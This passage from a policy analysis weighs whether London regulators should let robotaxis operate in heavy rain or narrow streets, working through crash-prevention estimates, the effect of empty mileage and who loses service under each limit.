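In ordinary conditions, the fleet prevents 9.9 crashes a year. In heavy rain, it either prevents 0.2 or causes an extra 1.6. A regulator who holds back the whole service until the heavy-rain question is settled therefore gives up about ten prevented crashes for each year of delay. One who allows the service but excludes heavy rain gives up 0.2 at most. If q is the probability that the cars are bad in heavy rain, excluding it prevents more crashes than it costs when:

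1.6q > 0.2(1 − q), so q > 1/9

The regulator should therefore bar the cars from driving in heavy rain unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that they can cope. On these figures, each objection is right about a different part of the service. The drawbacks of delay are a strong reason to allow driving in conditions where the evidence is good, but only a weak one to allow it in storms.

The example assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person, which favors the cars. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, some of whom would otherwise have taken a bus. If the fleet drives 1.5 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces, it prevents 3.3 crashes a year in ordinary conditions instead of 9.9. Companies are asked in the pilot guidance to monitor their empty mileage, which would help to establish the actual ratio.

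techUK also says that human error contributes to 88 per cent of road accidents. Even if software removed all of those errors, it could add its own. Few human drivers would follow two other cars into a closed construction zone.

### Who goes without a ride

Excluding storms or narrow streets from service is consistent with the draft safety principles, under which companies should stay within their cars' limits. Whether it is fair depends on who loses the service, how often, and what they can use instead.

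A storm limit affects everyone in the district at once, but for only a few hours a year if it starts at 20 millimetres of rain per hour. It is a sound limit for a small fleet but becomes a problem if robotaxis replace much of the existing taxi trade. In a district with 60 human-driven taxis and 40 robotaxis, a storm that stopped the robotaxis and raised demand by 30 per cent would leave 60 taxis to do the work of 130.

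A limit on service in narrow streets affects the same residents every day. Most of them could walk to the corner, but for someone who can walk only 50 metres, a pick-up point 100 metres away amounts to a refusal of service. Disabled residents may face a second barrier, since the London Assembly Transport Committee found that the vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible. Keeping cars from using narrow streets as through routes is easy to defend, because it barely inconveniences passengers and spares residents some traffic, but a permanent ban on pick-ups there is much harder to justify if the company has permission to serve the whole district.

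Offering refused customers a human-driven car at the same price would remove most of the unfairness. The Irish Times reports that Uber customers in London who decline a robotaxi get an ordinary car, so Uber can already do this. A company with only driverless cars would need an agreement with a taxi firm. It should also publish how many requests it refused on each street and in each band of rainfall, so that TfL can see which residents are going without a service before it decides on the next permit.
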